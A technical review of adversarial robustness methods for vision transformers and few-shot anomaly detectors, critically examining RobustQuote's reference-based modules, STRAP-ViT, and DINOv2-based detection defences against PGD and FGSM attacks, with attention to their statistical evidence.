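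In the example, the safe distance was 4. A perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 on a 32 × 32 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so L would have to be below about 2.3. The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the constants of all the layers. Seven transformer blocks contain 14 residual steps. Even if the part each step adds had a constant of only 1, adding it to the step's input could double a change, and the product would be 2¹⁴, or 16,384. The certified radius would then be about 0.0002. The real query probably moves much less than this bound allows, but this calculation cannot prove it.

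Attention makes the problem harder because the input affects both the attention weights and the values they multiply. As a result, ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews finite bounds for inputs within a limited region, but these grow with the number of tokens and the size of the vectors. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A certificate for the query would protect only the match between the input and the right reference, so a corrupted patch token could still change the class token later.

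### Where to place the module

Lemarchant and colleagues tested several positions in DeiT3-T, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks. They started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each version on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the references were hidden from the attacker. C&W-20 is 20-step PGD with the C&W loss. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages the four attacks.

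| Position | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W-20 | AutoAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 4 | 72.35 | 51.81 | 51.35 | 49.49 | 40.64 | 48.32 |
| After block 7 | 78.54 | 59.34 | 60.10 | 59.87 | 47.26 | 56.64 |
| After block 10 | 78.89 | 58.01 | 58.16 | 57.11 | 45.77 | 54.76 |
| After block 12 | 74.71 | 59.67 | 59.69 | 63.93 | 41.01 | 56.08 |
| Two modules, better pair | 77.42 | 56.01 | 55.71 | 54.80 | 45.89 | 53.10 |
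| Two modules, worse pair | 72.01 | 50.81 | 50.79 | 48.05 | 39.92 | 47.39 |

The position after block 7 has the highest average. Lemarchant and colleagues report a loss of only 0.5% or 1% at later positions, but the table gives 0.6 and 1.9 percentage points. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, and these differences are small enough that repeated training runs might change the order.

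The average does not show how much the results at block 12 differed between attacks. The module did best against C&W-20 there, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was more than six points lower than after block 7, and below the 45.56% of the same transformer trained without references. Only the classification head follows block 12, and it uses only the class token. The corrected patch tokens therefore do not affect the prediction, which depends entirely on the drawn references and their ten weights. The prediction may change a lot from one draw to the next, which would weaken an attack prepared for a different draw. AutoAttack, however, makes several attempts, each with new references, and needs only one to succeed.

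The clean accuracy at block 12 shows that replacing the class token with reference class tokens can work. The network classified 74.71% of the unattacked images correctly, even though the input affects the classification head only through the ten weights.

Lemarchant and colleagues attribute the poor result after block 4 to how the class token develops. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared what the residual connection carries forward at each layer with what the layer adds. In the first half of the network, the class token passed through largely unchanged, while the patch tokens received large additions. In the second half, the pattern reversed.

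The class token starts with the same values for every image, so after four blocks the class tokens of a cat and a truck may still be very similar. In that case their keys are also close together, and any query gives them similar attention scores. Ramsauer and colleagues show that when no stored vector stands out, attention returns roughly the average of all of them. The values also still contain little class information, so even a correct match would add little.

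Other measurements also show that class information reaches the class token late. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the final classification layer to the tokens after every block. The rank of the correct class in the class token improved with depth in all the transformers they tested, including one fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports a similar result for a CLIP image encoder. In the encoder's middle layers, a simple classifier extracted less class information from the class token than from ordinary patch tokens, but in the final layers it extracted more.

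This explains the lack of a benefit at block 4 better than it explains the drop in accuracy. The same transformer without references reached 79.41% clean accuracy, about seven points higher. Replacing a nearly empty class token should do little damage if later blocks can fill it from the patch tokens. Vilas and colleagues found that patch tokens do not need the class token to develop class information. In one transformer, 61% of patch tokens ranked the correct class first after the last block, and this share did not change when they blocked attention between the patch tokens and the class token. The extra drop at block 4 may come from the rectification module, which relies on the same uninformative weights, or from random variation between draws.

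A second module has the related drawback of discarding whatever the class token has gathered since the first, except what is reflected in the new attention weights. Both pairs of modules did worse than a single module at the weaker of the pair's two positions, and Lemarchant and colleagues suggest that the modules compete.

The best position for the replacement module may depend on training as well as architecture. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-block transformer on blurred or noisy images and applied its classification head to the class token after each block. On images with the same kind of corruption, the correct class first ranked highest at an earlier block than before fine-tuning, and the effect was stronger for blur than for noise. If training on adversarial images has a similar effect,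 the module could work at an earlier block, because the class token would contain the information needed for classification sooner.

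## Correcting patch tokens with reference patches

The purpose of RobustQuote's rectification module is to repair the patch tokens before the new class token gathers information from them. It computes a correction G from the input's patch tokens X and the patch tokens R₁ to R_C of the references, and adds it to X:

X̃ = X + G(X, R₁, …, R_C)

The result then passes through the same small two-layer network as the new class token. Unlike quotation, this step keeps the old tokens, so if an attack has changed a patch token by δ, the change disappears only if G supplies −δ. The module therefore has to estimate δ without access to the original, unattacked image.

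### Three forms of the correction

Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima describe three ways to compute G in *RobustQuote*. The baseline is ordinary self-attention among the input's patches:

G = P(softmax(Q(X)K(X)ᵀ/√D) V(X))

Q, K, V and P are learned linear maps, as in quotation, and each form has its own set. This formula contains no reference features, so any repair must rely on redundancy within the image. For example, one patch of fur might help restore another.

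Reference-aware self-attention also takes the content of its corrections from the input. It uses the references to decide which patches supply content and which receive it. For the reference image of each class c, the module computes two maps:

S_c = max(0, Q₁(X) K₁(R_c)ᵀ)

U_c = max(0, −Q₂(R_c) K₂(X)ᵀ)

An entry of S_c is large when an input patch resembles a reference patch. An entry of U_c is large when the two differ, because of the minus sign. The module combines the maps and applies the result to the input's values:

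A = Σ a_c U_cᵀ S_cᵀ, G = P(A V(X))

The sum runs over classes, and a_c is the weight quotation assigned to the reference of class c. Within each class, input patch i receives content from input patch j to the extent that some reference patch differs from i and resembles j.

Suppose that the only reference patch shows fur and has a class weight of 1, and that both maps use the same similarity scores. The input has a clean patch of fur, a clean patch of sky and a corrupted patch of fur.

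| Input patch | Similarity to the reference | Weight as source | Weight as target | Weight of clean fur in its correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fur | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean sky | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Corrupted fur | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The correction adds the most fur to the corrupted patch, as intended, but it also adds half as much to the sky because sky does not look like fur. Training can reduce such mistakes by learning different projections for the two maps. Still, most patches in an ordinary photograph differ from any given reference patch, so a difference alone is weak evidence of an attack.

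The paper places the dissimilarity map first in the product, which leaves the exact operation ambiguous. With the maps as defined above, this order matches the paper's verbal description only if both maps are transposed, as in the formula here. Without the transposes, the product would relate reference patches to each other, although the values it multiplies belong to input patches. The reverse order without transposes would relate input patches to each other, but it would copy content from the unlike patches to the like ones.

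The third form, reconstruction, takes the content from the references. Its most natural reading is

B_c = softmax(Q(R_c)K(X)ᵀ/√D), G = P(Σ a_c B_cᵀ V(R_c))

The paper's formula is also incomplete here, because it places the values outside the sum over classes and so does not specify which reference image supplies them. The queries come from the references and the keys from the input, the reverse of quotation. The softmax therefore makes each reference patch's weights sum to one across the input patches, but the weights an input patch receives from each reference image can sum to anything from 0 to N. If many reference patches attend to the same input patch, the correction can be much larger than any single value vector, whereas quotation always produces a weighted average of clean vectors.

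Both forms that use references compare every input patch with every patch of every reference. With ten classes, each comparison of an input with the full set of references requires 10N² scores, ten times as many as self-attention within one image.

### Attention maps that subtract or multiply

The negated similarity in the reference-aware form partly resembles the subtraction in differential attention, which computes two attention maps, A₁ and A₂, and uses A₁ − λA₂. The subtraction should cancel attention to irrelevant parts of an image. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can also make the network easier to attack. If a small change to the input pushes the two maps in opposite directions, their difference changes more than either map alone. When the maps are equally sensitive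 and λ has its usual starting value of 0.8, the difference is up to 1.8 times as sensitive as one map, but only 0.2 times as sensitive if both maps move in the same direction.

In experiments without adversarial training, a one-layer transformer with differential attention was easier to fool than one with standard attention. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the attack succeeded on 40.74% of trials when λ started at 0.5, 84.98% when it started at 0.8, and 41.64% when it started at 0.95. Adding layers lowered the success rate at 1/255 to below that of standard attention, but at 4/255 attacks succeeded very often against both.

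RobustQuote changes the sign of a score rather than subtracting one map from another, so these results do not transfer directly to it. Changing the sign does not make a score more sensitive, and Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima also note that the projections could learn the minus sign themselves. However, the reference-aware form multiplies its two maps, which can amplify a change in a similar way. In the example above, if an attack lowered the corrupted patch's similarity from −2 to −3 and raised the source's from 3 to 4, the weight of the correction would double from 6 to 12. The max function sets no upper limit on the weights, whereas a softmax would make each row sum to one.

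### A loss that asks for larger corrections under attack

An extra training loss should make the module react strongly to attacked images and weakly to clean ones. In each training step, the network processes a clean image and an attacked version of it. Let g be the correction for one patch of the clean image and g′ the correction for the same patch of the attacked image. The loss penalises the amount by which the clean correction exceeds a set fraction τ of the attacked one:

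max(0, ‖g‖ − τ‖g′‖)

The paper divides this excess by the length of a correction and averages over all patches. With the chosen τ = 0.5, the clean correction may be at most half as long as the attacked one. If the attacked correction has length 4, a clean correction of length 2 has no excess, while one of length 3 has an excess of 1.

The complete training loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_cls + λ L_rect

where L_cls is the TRADES loss and L_rect is the new term. This λ is unrelated to the one in differential attention. Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima set it to 0.1.

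L_rect depends only on the relative lengths of the corrections. Because of the division, it stays the same if all corrections shrink by the same factor, so the module could meet the target with corrections too small to matter. L_rect also doesn't depend on whether the corrections point in a direction that cancels the damage. Only L_cls does, since cancelling the damage improves classification.

At inference, the module receives a single image, with no clean version for comparison. To make its corrections twice as long under attack, it has to distinguish attacked images from clean ones using only their tokens, so L_rect in effect trains it as an attack detector. The paper does not report the lengths of the corrections on clean and attacked test images, which would show directly whether this worked.

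### The ablation on CIFAR-10

Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima compared the three forms with two controls. One control removed the module and its loss, and the other replaced the attention weights with a random matrix. All versions kept the separate quotation module. The attack budget was 8/255, and the attacker did not know which references were drawn. The last column shows the average across the four attacks.

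| Rectification | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W-20 | AutoAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.88 | 59.33 | 59.63 | 59.53 | 47.24 | 56.43 |
| Random matrix | 78.88 | 58.96 | 59.98 | 59.84 | 47.17 | 56.49 |
| Self-attention | 78.11 | 59.28 | 59.30 | 59.49 | 47.27 | 56.34 |
| Reference-aware | 78.71 | 59.53 | 60.07 | 59.77 | 46.85 | 56.56 |
| Reconstruction | 78.54 | 59.34 | 60.10 | 59.87 | 47.26 | 56.64 |

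It is unclear which form produced the paper's main results. According to the description of the experiments, they used the reference-aware form, but the headline figures are identical to those in the table's reconstruction row. In the text, the reference-aware form also beats reconstruction by 0.05 points, but in the table reconstruction is ahead by 0.04 points when the average includes clean accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the labels of the table's last two rows are swapped, which would resolve both contradictions.

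In either case, the differences are tiny. Reconstruction beats no rectification by 0.01 points under PGD-20, 0.47 under PGD-100, 0.34 under C&W-20 and 0.02 under AutoAttack. The random matrix comes within 0.16 points of the best average, and self-attention does slightly worse than no module.

If a network correctly classifies a share p of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/10,000). For an accuracy of 59%, this is 0.49 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends almost one point in each direction. For two networks tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be about 0.7 points.

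Here, the comparison is more precise because both networks classify the same images, and an image that is easy or hard for both does not affect the difference. What matters is how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens for a share d of the images, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/10,000):

| Images that only one network gets right | Standard error of the difference |
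|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 points |
| 5% | 0.22 points |
| 10% | 0.32 points |
| 20% | 0.45 points |

The largest gain, 0.47 points, would pass the usual 5% significance test only if the two networks disagreed on less than about 5.7% of the test images, a share the paper does not report. Networks trained separately and tested with random references probably disagree more often than that, particularly on attacked images. The gain is also the largest of four, so it is more likely to be due to chance than the result of a single planned comparison would be. If the networks disagreed on 10% of images, the test set would need about 100,000 images for a true difference of 0.2 points to be twice its standard error.

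The paper again reports one result for each design, and a paired test doesn't measure how much results would vary across repeated training runs. Neither reviewer asked for such runs in the published peer review. The ablation is therefore not good evidence that rectification improves robustness. It leaves open a small benefit but makes a large one under these attacks unlikely.

Nearly all of *RobustQuote*'s gain over ARD+PRM, an adversarial training method for vision transformers, comes from parts of the method other than the rectification module. In the ablation, ARD+PRM averages 48.88% under the four attacks. RobustQuote scores 7.6 points higher without rectification and 7.8 points higher with it. This contradicts the authors' explanation in peer review, which attributed a 7.7-point gain on CIFAR-10 to the extra computation in the module's cross-attention. No version has rectification without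 quotation, so the experiments do not test whether the module would help a network that keeps its own class token.

The loss settings had equally little effect over most of their range. With τ = 1, which only requires corrections for clean images to be no longer than those for attacked images, average accuracy under attack was 56.68%, compared with 56.64% for the chosen value of 0.5. The chosen value has the higher average only when clean accuracy is included. Reducing τ to 0.1 gave an average under attack of 56.42%.

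Turning the loss off with λ = 0 gave 56.47%, almost the same as removing the module. At λ = 0.9, the average under attack fell to 48.64% and clean accuracy to 70.25%, far larger drops than sampling error can explain. At that setting, the classification loss, which is the only part of the training that rewards correct answers, has only a tenth of the total weight.

### Can a network recognise corrupted tokens?

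Rectification may contribute so little because the traces of an attack inside a transformer are hard to recognise. Two of the RobustQuote authors had already looked for such traces. Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, compared clean and attacked versions of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They used several transformers trained without attacked images and four measurements:

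- the ratio of fine to coarse detail in the image, computed from its frequencies
- the entropy of the predicted class probabilities
- the attention distance, which is how far apart in the image the patches are that attend to each other
- the similarity between the features of different layers

They used the Bhattacharyya coefficient to measure how much the distributions for clean and attacked images overlapped. It is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap.

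The two measurements of internal features separated the images poorly. In ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, PGD with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) reduced accuracy from 81.38% to 6.50%, yet the overlap for layer similarity was 0.99 even in the layer that reacted most. A single-step FGSM attack with a budget of 0.062 (about 16/255) left accuracy higher, at 10.62%, but was easier to detect, with an overlap of 0.93 for layer similarity and 0.85 for attention distance in the most responsive part of the network.

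These overlaps limit the accuracy of any detector that uses only the measured quantity. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, its accuracy can be at most ½(1 + √(1 − BC²)), where BC is the coefficient. That limit is 57% for an overlap of 0.99 and 76% for an overlap of 0.85, compared with 50% for guessing.

Image frequencies and output entropy were more promising, but they also worked mainly for large perturbations. The frequency ratio differed visibly only under FGSM. Entropy was more useful in one type of transformer than in another, and a detector based on it alone would have raised many false alarms or missed many attacks. In general, the signals depended on the size of the perturbation and not on whether it fooled the network. Lemarchant and colleagues concluded that well-optimised attacks with very small budgets were effective and that these measurements could not detect them.

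The study does not prove that RobustQuote's module must fail. It summarised features over a whole image or a batch of images, while rectification is trained to compare individual patches with clean ones. Its PGD attacks were also weaker than the 8/255 attacks used to test RobustQuote. For FGSM at about 8/255, the overlap in internal features was slightly lower, at 0.96 to 0.98. The study also found a reaction around block 7 of ViT-S/16, and RobustQuote's module follows block 7 of a different transformer.

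However, adversarial training could make recognition harder. If the TRADES penalty makes clean and attacked images more alike in their patch tokens as well as their outputs, the module has less to detect. The rectification loss then trains the module to react strongly to a difference that the rest of the training tends to remove.

### Visible patches are easier to find

Recognition works better for visible adversarial patches, where the attacker can change only a small region of the image but can put any colours there, as with a sticker. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the affected tokens before the first transformer block, when attention has not yet spread the damage across the image.

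STRAP-ViT applies a softmax to the D numbers of each patch token, which turns them into a probability distribution p. It compares p with a reference distribution q, the average of p over clean images at the same position. The score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

where m is the midpoint between p and q. The defence can set a threshold for the score from clean images, but in the experiments it alters the highest-scoring tokens, between two and eight of about 200. It puts these through a random sequence of transformations that remove extreme values and much of the information. The clean images serve only as a stored average, so there is no reference draw for an attacker to guess.

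On ImageNet, a sticker of 40 × 40 pixels reduced the accuracy of ViT-Base from 80.5% to 3.6%. With STRAP-ViT, accuracy under this attack was 78.8%, and the defence lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They limited the sticker's score to the highest score in the clean image and optimised the sticker to survive the transformations. They report that accuracy fell by no more than 15% from the clean baseline, but give no detailed results.

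Their tables need checking, because one top-5 accuracy is 100.3% and three rows for an attack with several stickers repeat the figures for a different attack with one sticker. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025), which filters out suspicious regions, reports a much lower accuracy of 46.3% on ImageNet under four stickers that each cover 1% of the image. The attacks and networks differ, so the two results are not directly comparable.

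*Detect and Suppress* (2026) offers separate evidence that stickers leave a recognisable trace. It examines models that control robots from camera images and text instructions. Several internal features followed the presence of a sticker as the researchers switched it on and off. Their defence suppresses one of these features, but only when a simple linear detector finds an attack, because constant suppression can harm performance on clean images. RobustQuote's rectification loss also aims to leave clean images mostly alone, but it relies on gradually changing the size of the correction instead of using a separate detector.

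In principle, reference-aware self-attention is also better suited to stickers than to the attacks in the RobustQuote experiments. A sticker leaves most input patches unchanged, so they could supply clean content for the damaged ones. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 may change every patch, including those that still resemble a reference. By block 7, attention has also mixed information from the whole image into each token, so tokens treated as clean may carry part of the perturbation into the correction. The module might have more effect against stickers, but Lemarchant, Liu and Nakashima did not test this.

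## Matching patches to a few reference images in a frozen model

An anomaly detector decides whether an image shows something that normal examples do not, such as a scratch on a metal part. In few-shot detection, the detector has only k normal images of each product as references and no examples of defects. It measures how far each patch of the input lies from the nearest reference patch but, unlike RobustQuote, does not change the input's features.

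The features come from a frozen copy of DINOv2, which learned them without labels from a large image collection.

### Distance to the memory bank

Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *AnomalyDINO*, store the patch tokens of all k reference images in a memory bank M. For a test image with patch tokens z₁ to z_N, they compute

d(z, m) = 1 − z·m / (‖z‖ ‖m‖)

s_j = min over m in M of d(z_j, m)

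S = mean of the largest 1% of s₁, …, s_N

The cosine distance d is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The patch score s_j is the distance to the nearest reference patch, and S is the score of the whole image. DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches, so a 448 × 448 image has 1,024 of them, and the top 1% is about ten patches. Four reference images give a bank of 4,096 vectors.

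Damm and colleagues average the highest 1% of patch distances because a small defect changes only a few patches. They do not use only the highest distance because a bank built from a few images has gaps, so a harmless patch may be far from everything in it. To locate a defect, the detector enlarges the grid of patch distances to the size of the image and smooths it. For some products, it also ignores background patches or adds rotated copies of the references to the bank.

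The usual measure of detection is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. On MVTec-AD, a standard benchmark with 15 categories of industrial objects and textures, Damm and colleagues reached 96.5% with a single reference image, compared with 83.4% for PatchCore, an older memory-bank detector that uses features from a supervised network. With four references they reached 97.6%. On VisA, which has 12 categories with more complex scenes, four references gave 91.3%.

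Newer detectors use the normal images differently. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (Zhai et al.) trains a small operator that projects features onto the manifold of natural images. *ProCon* (2026) reconstructs each test patch as a soft combination of stored patches and treats the remaining difference as evidence of a defect. This reconstruction resembles RobustQuote's quotation, but ProCon keeps the difference between the input and the mixture, while RobustQuote discards it.

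### How an attack reverses the ranking

The attacker has two possible goals: to make a normal product look defective, or to make a defective one pass. Suppose a normal patch is at an angle of 10° to its nearest reference and a defective patch is at 50°. An attack that can turn each token by 30° produces these distances:

| Patch | Angle before | Distance before | Angle after | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
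| Normal | 10° | 0.015 | 40° | 0.234 |
| Defective | 50° | 0.357 | 20° | 0.060 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.15, the detector was right about both patches before the attack and is wrong about both afterwards.

The top-1% rule makes it easier to cause a false alarm than to hide a defect. To give an image a score of 0.234, the attacker needs to raise only ten of its 1,024 patches to that value. To hide a defect that covers 20 patches, the attacker has to lower the scores of nearly all of them. If nine stay at 0.357 and the rest drop to 0.060, the image score is still 0.33.

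An attacker can hide a defect by moving its patch close to any one vector in the bank, but can cause a false alarm only by moving a normal patch away from all of them. Adding reference images therefore makes defects easier to hide and false alarms harder to cause.

Clean references give such a detector almost no protection by themselves. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) attacked PatchCore with 1,000 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, raising the anomaly scores of normal images and lowering those of defective ones. AUROC on MVTec-AD fell from 99.1% to 3.9%, which means that attacked normal images almost always scored higher than attacked defective ones. An adversarially trained feature extractor raised AUROC under attack only to 14.3% and lowered clean AUROC to 92.3%. Adding attacked normal images to the bank did not help.

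This differs from the earlier whole-image searches, where adversarially trained features helped considerably. A photograph of a dog can move some way in feature space and still have other dogs as its nearest neighbours. An anomaly detector has to respond to small distances, because a scratch may change a token only slightly. An attack can easily produce or cancel a change of that size.

### Gradients for a nearest-neighbour detector

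In October 2025, Khan and Krawczyk studied attacks on AnomalyDINO in *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, but proposed no defence. They held that the detector's nearest-neighbour search rules out direct gradients, so they trained a linear classifier on the frozen DINOv2 features to label patches as normal or defective. They used the classifier's gradient to alter the image in a single FGSM step, and the detector then scored the altered image without the classifier.

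With four references, this one-step attack at 8/255 lowered AUROC from 97.55% to 59.68% on MVTec-AD and from 91.22% to 52.16% on VisA. Adding references gave the detector a fuller picture of what is normal but did not make it more robust to this attack. Going from one reference to 16 raised clean AUROC on MVTec-AD from 96.52% to 98.29%, while attacked AUROC stayed at about 61%.

The same version tests a way to flag attacked images. Khan and Krawczyk used a fifth of the test images, with their labels, to fit a logistic function that turns the score S into a probability of a defect. They then measured the entropy of that probability, which peaks at 0.69 when the probability is 0.5. With four references, average entropy on MVTec-AD was 0.10 for clean images and 0.51 for attacked ones. This method may work only against weak attacks. FGSM left normal and defective images with similar scores, and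 the fitted probability is close to 0.5 for scores in the middle. An attack that fully reversed the ranking of normal and defective images could produce wrong answers with low entropy.

Khan and Krawczyk later revised the paper under the title *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*. The revision replaces the linear classifier with the DistanceProbe, a small network g that predicts how far a patch token is from the bank:

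g(z) ≈ min over m in M of d(z, m)

PGD can follow the gradient of g back through DINOv2 to the pixels. The probe is a better stand-in than the classifier because it predicts the quantity that the detector uses. A perturbation can cross the classifier's boundary with little change in the distance to the bank.

Training the probe requires distances to the real bank, so this attacker has in effect seen the reference images. The bank is also the same for every test image, so the attacker does not have to guess a random selection of references.

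However, the attacker does not need a probe. Unlike the vote in deep k-nearest neighbours, the distance to the nearest stored vector changes smoothly except where two neighbours tie. If z and its nearest reference m both have length one, the gradient of the distance with respect to z, with its length held fixed, is

∇d = (z·m) z − m

An attacker can find the nearest reference, step along or against this gradient, and search again. The mean of the top 1% also has a usable gradient, though at each step it covers only the ten or so highest-scoring patches. A smooth probe may sometimes guide PGD better because it does not jump when the nearest neighbour changes. A thorough test would run both attacks and report the lower score.

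The use of a probe could matter a great deal. On MPDD, a dataset of metal parts in six categories, Khan and Krawczyk's probe attack reduced the undefended detector's AUROC to about 32%. Nafez and colleagues reduced PatchCore's to 6.8% on the same dataset with the same budget. The probe is not the only possible reason for the gap, because their attack used 1,000 steps, compared with 20 for the probe attack, and the features were different.

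### PatchShift and the FeaturePurifier

The revised paper adds two defences and leaves DINOv2 unchanged. PatchShift moves the image by a few random pixels several times, scores each shifted copy, and takes the median score. Moving the image changes which pixels fall into which patch, so a perturbation tuned to one alignment may lose part of its effect at another. If five shifts give a normal patch distances of 0.23, 0.05, 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, the median is 0.06, while the mean is 0.12. The median fails once the attack works for more than half of the shifts.

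PatchShift draws new shifts at every inference. It relies on unpredictability, like RobustQuote's random references, but needs no extra images to produce it.

The FeaturePurifier tries to undo the damage in each patch token before the detector compares it with the bank. It is a small residual network r:

z̃ = z + r(z)

Its training data consist only of the k reference images and altered copies of them. Khan and Krawczyk make some of the copies with the probe-driven PGD attack. They also add four copies of each reference with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.03, close to 8/255). r learns to restore each altered token to the clean token at the same position. RobustQuote's patch correction has the same residual form but no such explicit target.

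All of these targets are normal patches. An attack on a normal image moves tokens away from the bank, and the purifier can learn to move them back. An attack on a defective image moves tokens towards the bank, so the purifier would have to move them away again to restore the defect, but its training includes no examples of this. If it mainly learns to pull tokens towards normal ones, it could prevent false alarms and still help an attacker hide defects. Separate results for the two kinds of attack would show whether this happens, since AUROC combines them.

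### Results with four reference images

AUROC can also measure localisation, with pixels in place of images, but it can then look better than the detector deserves. Damm and colleagues note that 97.26% of the pixels in MVTec-AD and 99.45% of those in VisA are normal, and advise against relying on pixel AUROC alone. Per-region overlap (PRO) gives every defect the same weight regardless of its size. If A_t is the set of pixels with a score above a threshold t, and C₁ to C_R are the separate defect regions, then

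PRO(t) = (1/R) Σ |A_t ∩ C_r| / |C_r|

If a detector finds all 900 pixels of a long scratch and none of the 100 pixels of a dent, it has found 90% of the defective pixels, but its PRO is 50%. The reported value is an average over thresholds, usually those that flag at most 30% of normal pixels.

The table gives Khan and Krawczyk's results for the defended detector with k = 4. The attack is PGD-20 with a budget of 8/255, and each figure is an average over three choices of reference images.

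| Dataset | Image AUROC, clean / attacked | Pixel AUROC, clean / attacked | PRO, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7 / 76.2 | 97.3 / 81.1 | 91.9 / 64.4 |
| VisA | 89.5 / 61.8 | 98.3 / 91.2 | 91.3 / 72.1 |
| MPDD | 76.3 / 59.4 | 93.9 / 77.2 | 84.4 / 59.2 |

The headline gains over the undefended detector under attack, about 27 points in image AUROC and 51 points in PRO, are the smallest across the three datasets. The AUROC gain is from MPDD and the PRO gain is from VisA, so the undefended detector scored about 32% AUROC on MPDD and 21% PRO on VisA. On MVTec-AD, it must have scored at most about 49% AUROC and 13% PRO.

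The defence restores localisation better than detection. On VisA, an attacked normal image still ranks above an attacked defective one in 38% of pairs, which is too often for the detector to be very useful for inspection.

Khan and Krawczyk report that clean performance stays within 3% of the undefended detector's. Most of their results fit this, but PRO on MPDD falls by 6.1 points. Much of that loss seems to come from one category, a white bracket, whose clean PRO is 61.4% with four references and 90.4% with one. The category's PRO has a standard deviation of 15 points across the three choices of references, so a few unlucky reference images may be responsible.

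The purifier contributes most of the gain in image and pixel AUROC, while the median over shifts mainly improves PRO. With a single shift, and therefore no median, the detector processes 103 images per second, 1.2 times slower than without a defence, and only PRO drops noticeably. Each additional shift requires another pass through DINOv2, although a graphics processor can run these passes together.

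More references do help the defended detector. These are its scores under attack, as image AUROC / PRO:

| References | MVTec-AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1 / 53.4 | 51.6 / 67.2 | 52.1 / 48.3 |
| 2 | 72.9 / 59.4 | 57.4 / 68.8 | 52.5 / 54.6 |
| 4 | 76.2 / 64.4 | 61.8 / 72.1 | 59.4 / 59.2 |
| 8 | 82.6 / 67.9 | 62.0 / 73.3 | 60.8 / 62.9 |

Each extra reference image enlarges the bank and gives the purifier more training data. The extra training data probably matters more, because a larger bank did not help the undefended detector in the FGSM test. That comparison is imperfect because the attacks differ. A direct test would enlarge the bank while training the purifier on the same few images.

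Attacked AUROC varies widely between products. On MVTec-AD with four references, it averages 95% for the five textures, such as leather and carpet, and 67% for the ten objects. Textures repeat, so a few images may contain nearly every kind of normal patch many times over. The two lowest scores are 24% for screws and 54% for hazelnuts, the only two categories for which the bank contains rotated copies of the references, with eight orientations of each image. A bank eight times as large gives a defective patch more normal patches to match. This may explain the low scores, but two categories are too few to establish it, and screws are the hardest category even without an attack.

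Larger versions of DINOv2 did worse. On MVTec-AD, attacked AUROC was 76.2% with the small model, 68.0% with the base model and 69.8% with the large one, and PRO was 64.4%, 51.3% and 46.1% respectively. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that deeper networks amplify small changes more, but this cannot explain the gap between the small and base models, which both have 12 blocks. The purifier's task is also harder in the larger models, because it has to learn corrections for longer vectors from the same four images.

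The defence still reaches 93.6% AUROC on MVTec-AD under an ℓ2 attack, almost the same as without an attack, but Khan and Krawczyk attribute this to the attack being weaker. Its ℓ2 budget was only 64/255, or about 0.25. On a 448 × 448 colour image, a perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 24, nearly a hundred times as much.

### The adaptive attack

The main PGD attack does not take the defence into account, and the purifier was trained on perturbations from the same kind of attack. The revised paper therefore includes an adaptive attack, in which the attacker has the purifier's weights and knows how PatchShift chooses its shifts, but not which ones it will draw. This attack averages over ten random shifts, as in EOT, and passes gradients through the purifier.

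This attack did less damage than plain PGD on VisA, so AUROC stayed above 61.8% and PRO above 72.1%. It also lowered PRO less than plain PGD did on MVTec-AD, so PRO stayed above 64.4% there.

These results are weaker evidence for the defence than they appear. An attacker who knows everything about the defence can still run the plain attack, so a well-optimised adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. When it does less, the optimisation has probably failed. The purifier may give misleading gradients, or ten shifts and the chosen number of steps may be too few. The lower of the two attacks' scores is the better estimate of robustness, and even that may be too high.

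The paper also does not specify how the adaptive attack handles the nearest-neighbour step. If the attack uses the DistanceProbe, it targets an approximation of the detector. The probe learned to predict distances for ordinary DINOv2 features and could be less accurate for purified ones. A stricter test would attack the true distances, with gradients through the purifier and many more steps.

### Adversarial training on the full dataset

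Nafez and colleagues' detector, PatchGuard, uses no reference images at inference. It learns what is normal from the full set of normal training images and stores this in the randomly initialised weights of a small vision transformer. VisA alone has 9,621 normal images, of which a four-shot detector uses 48.

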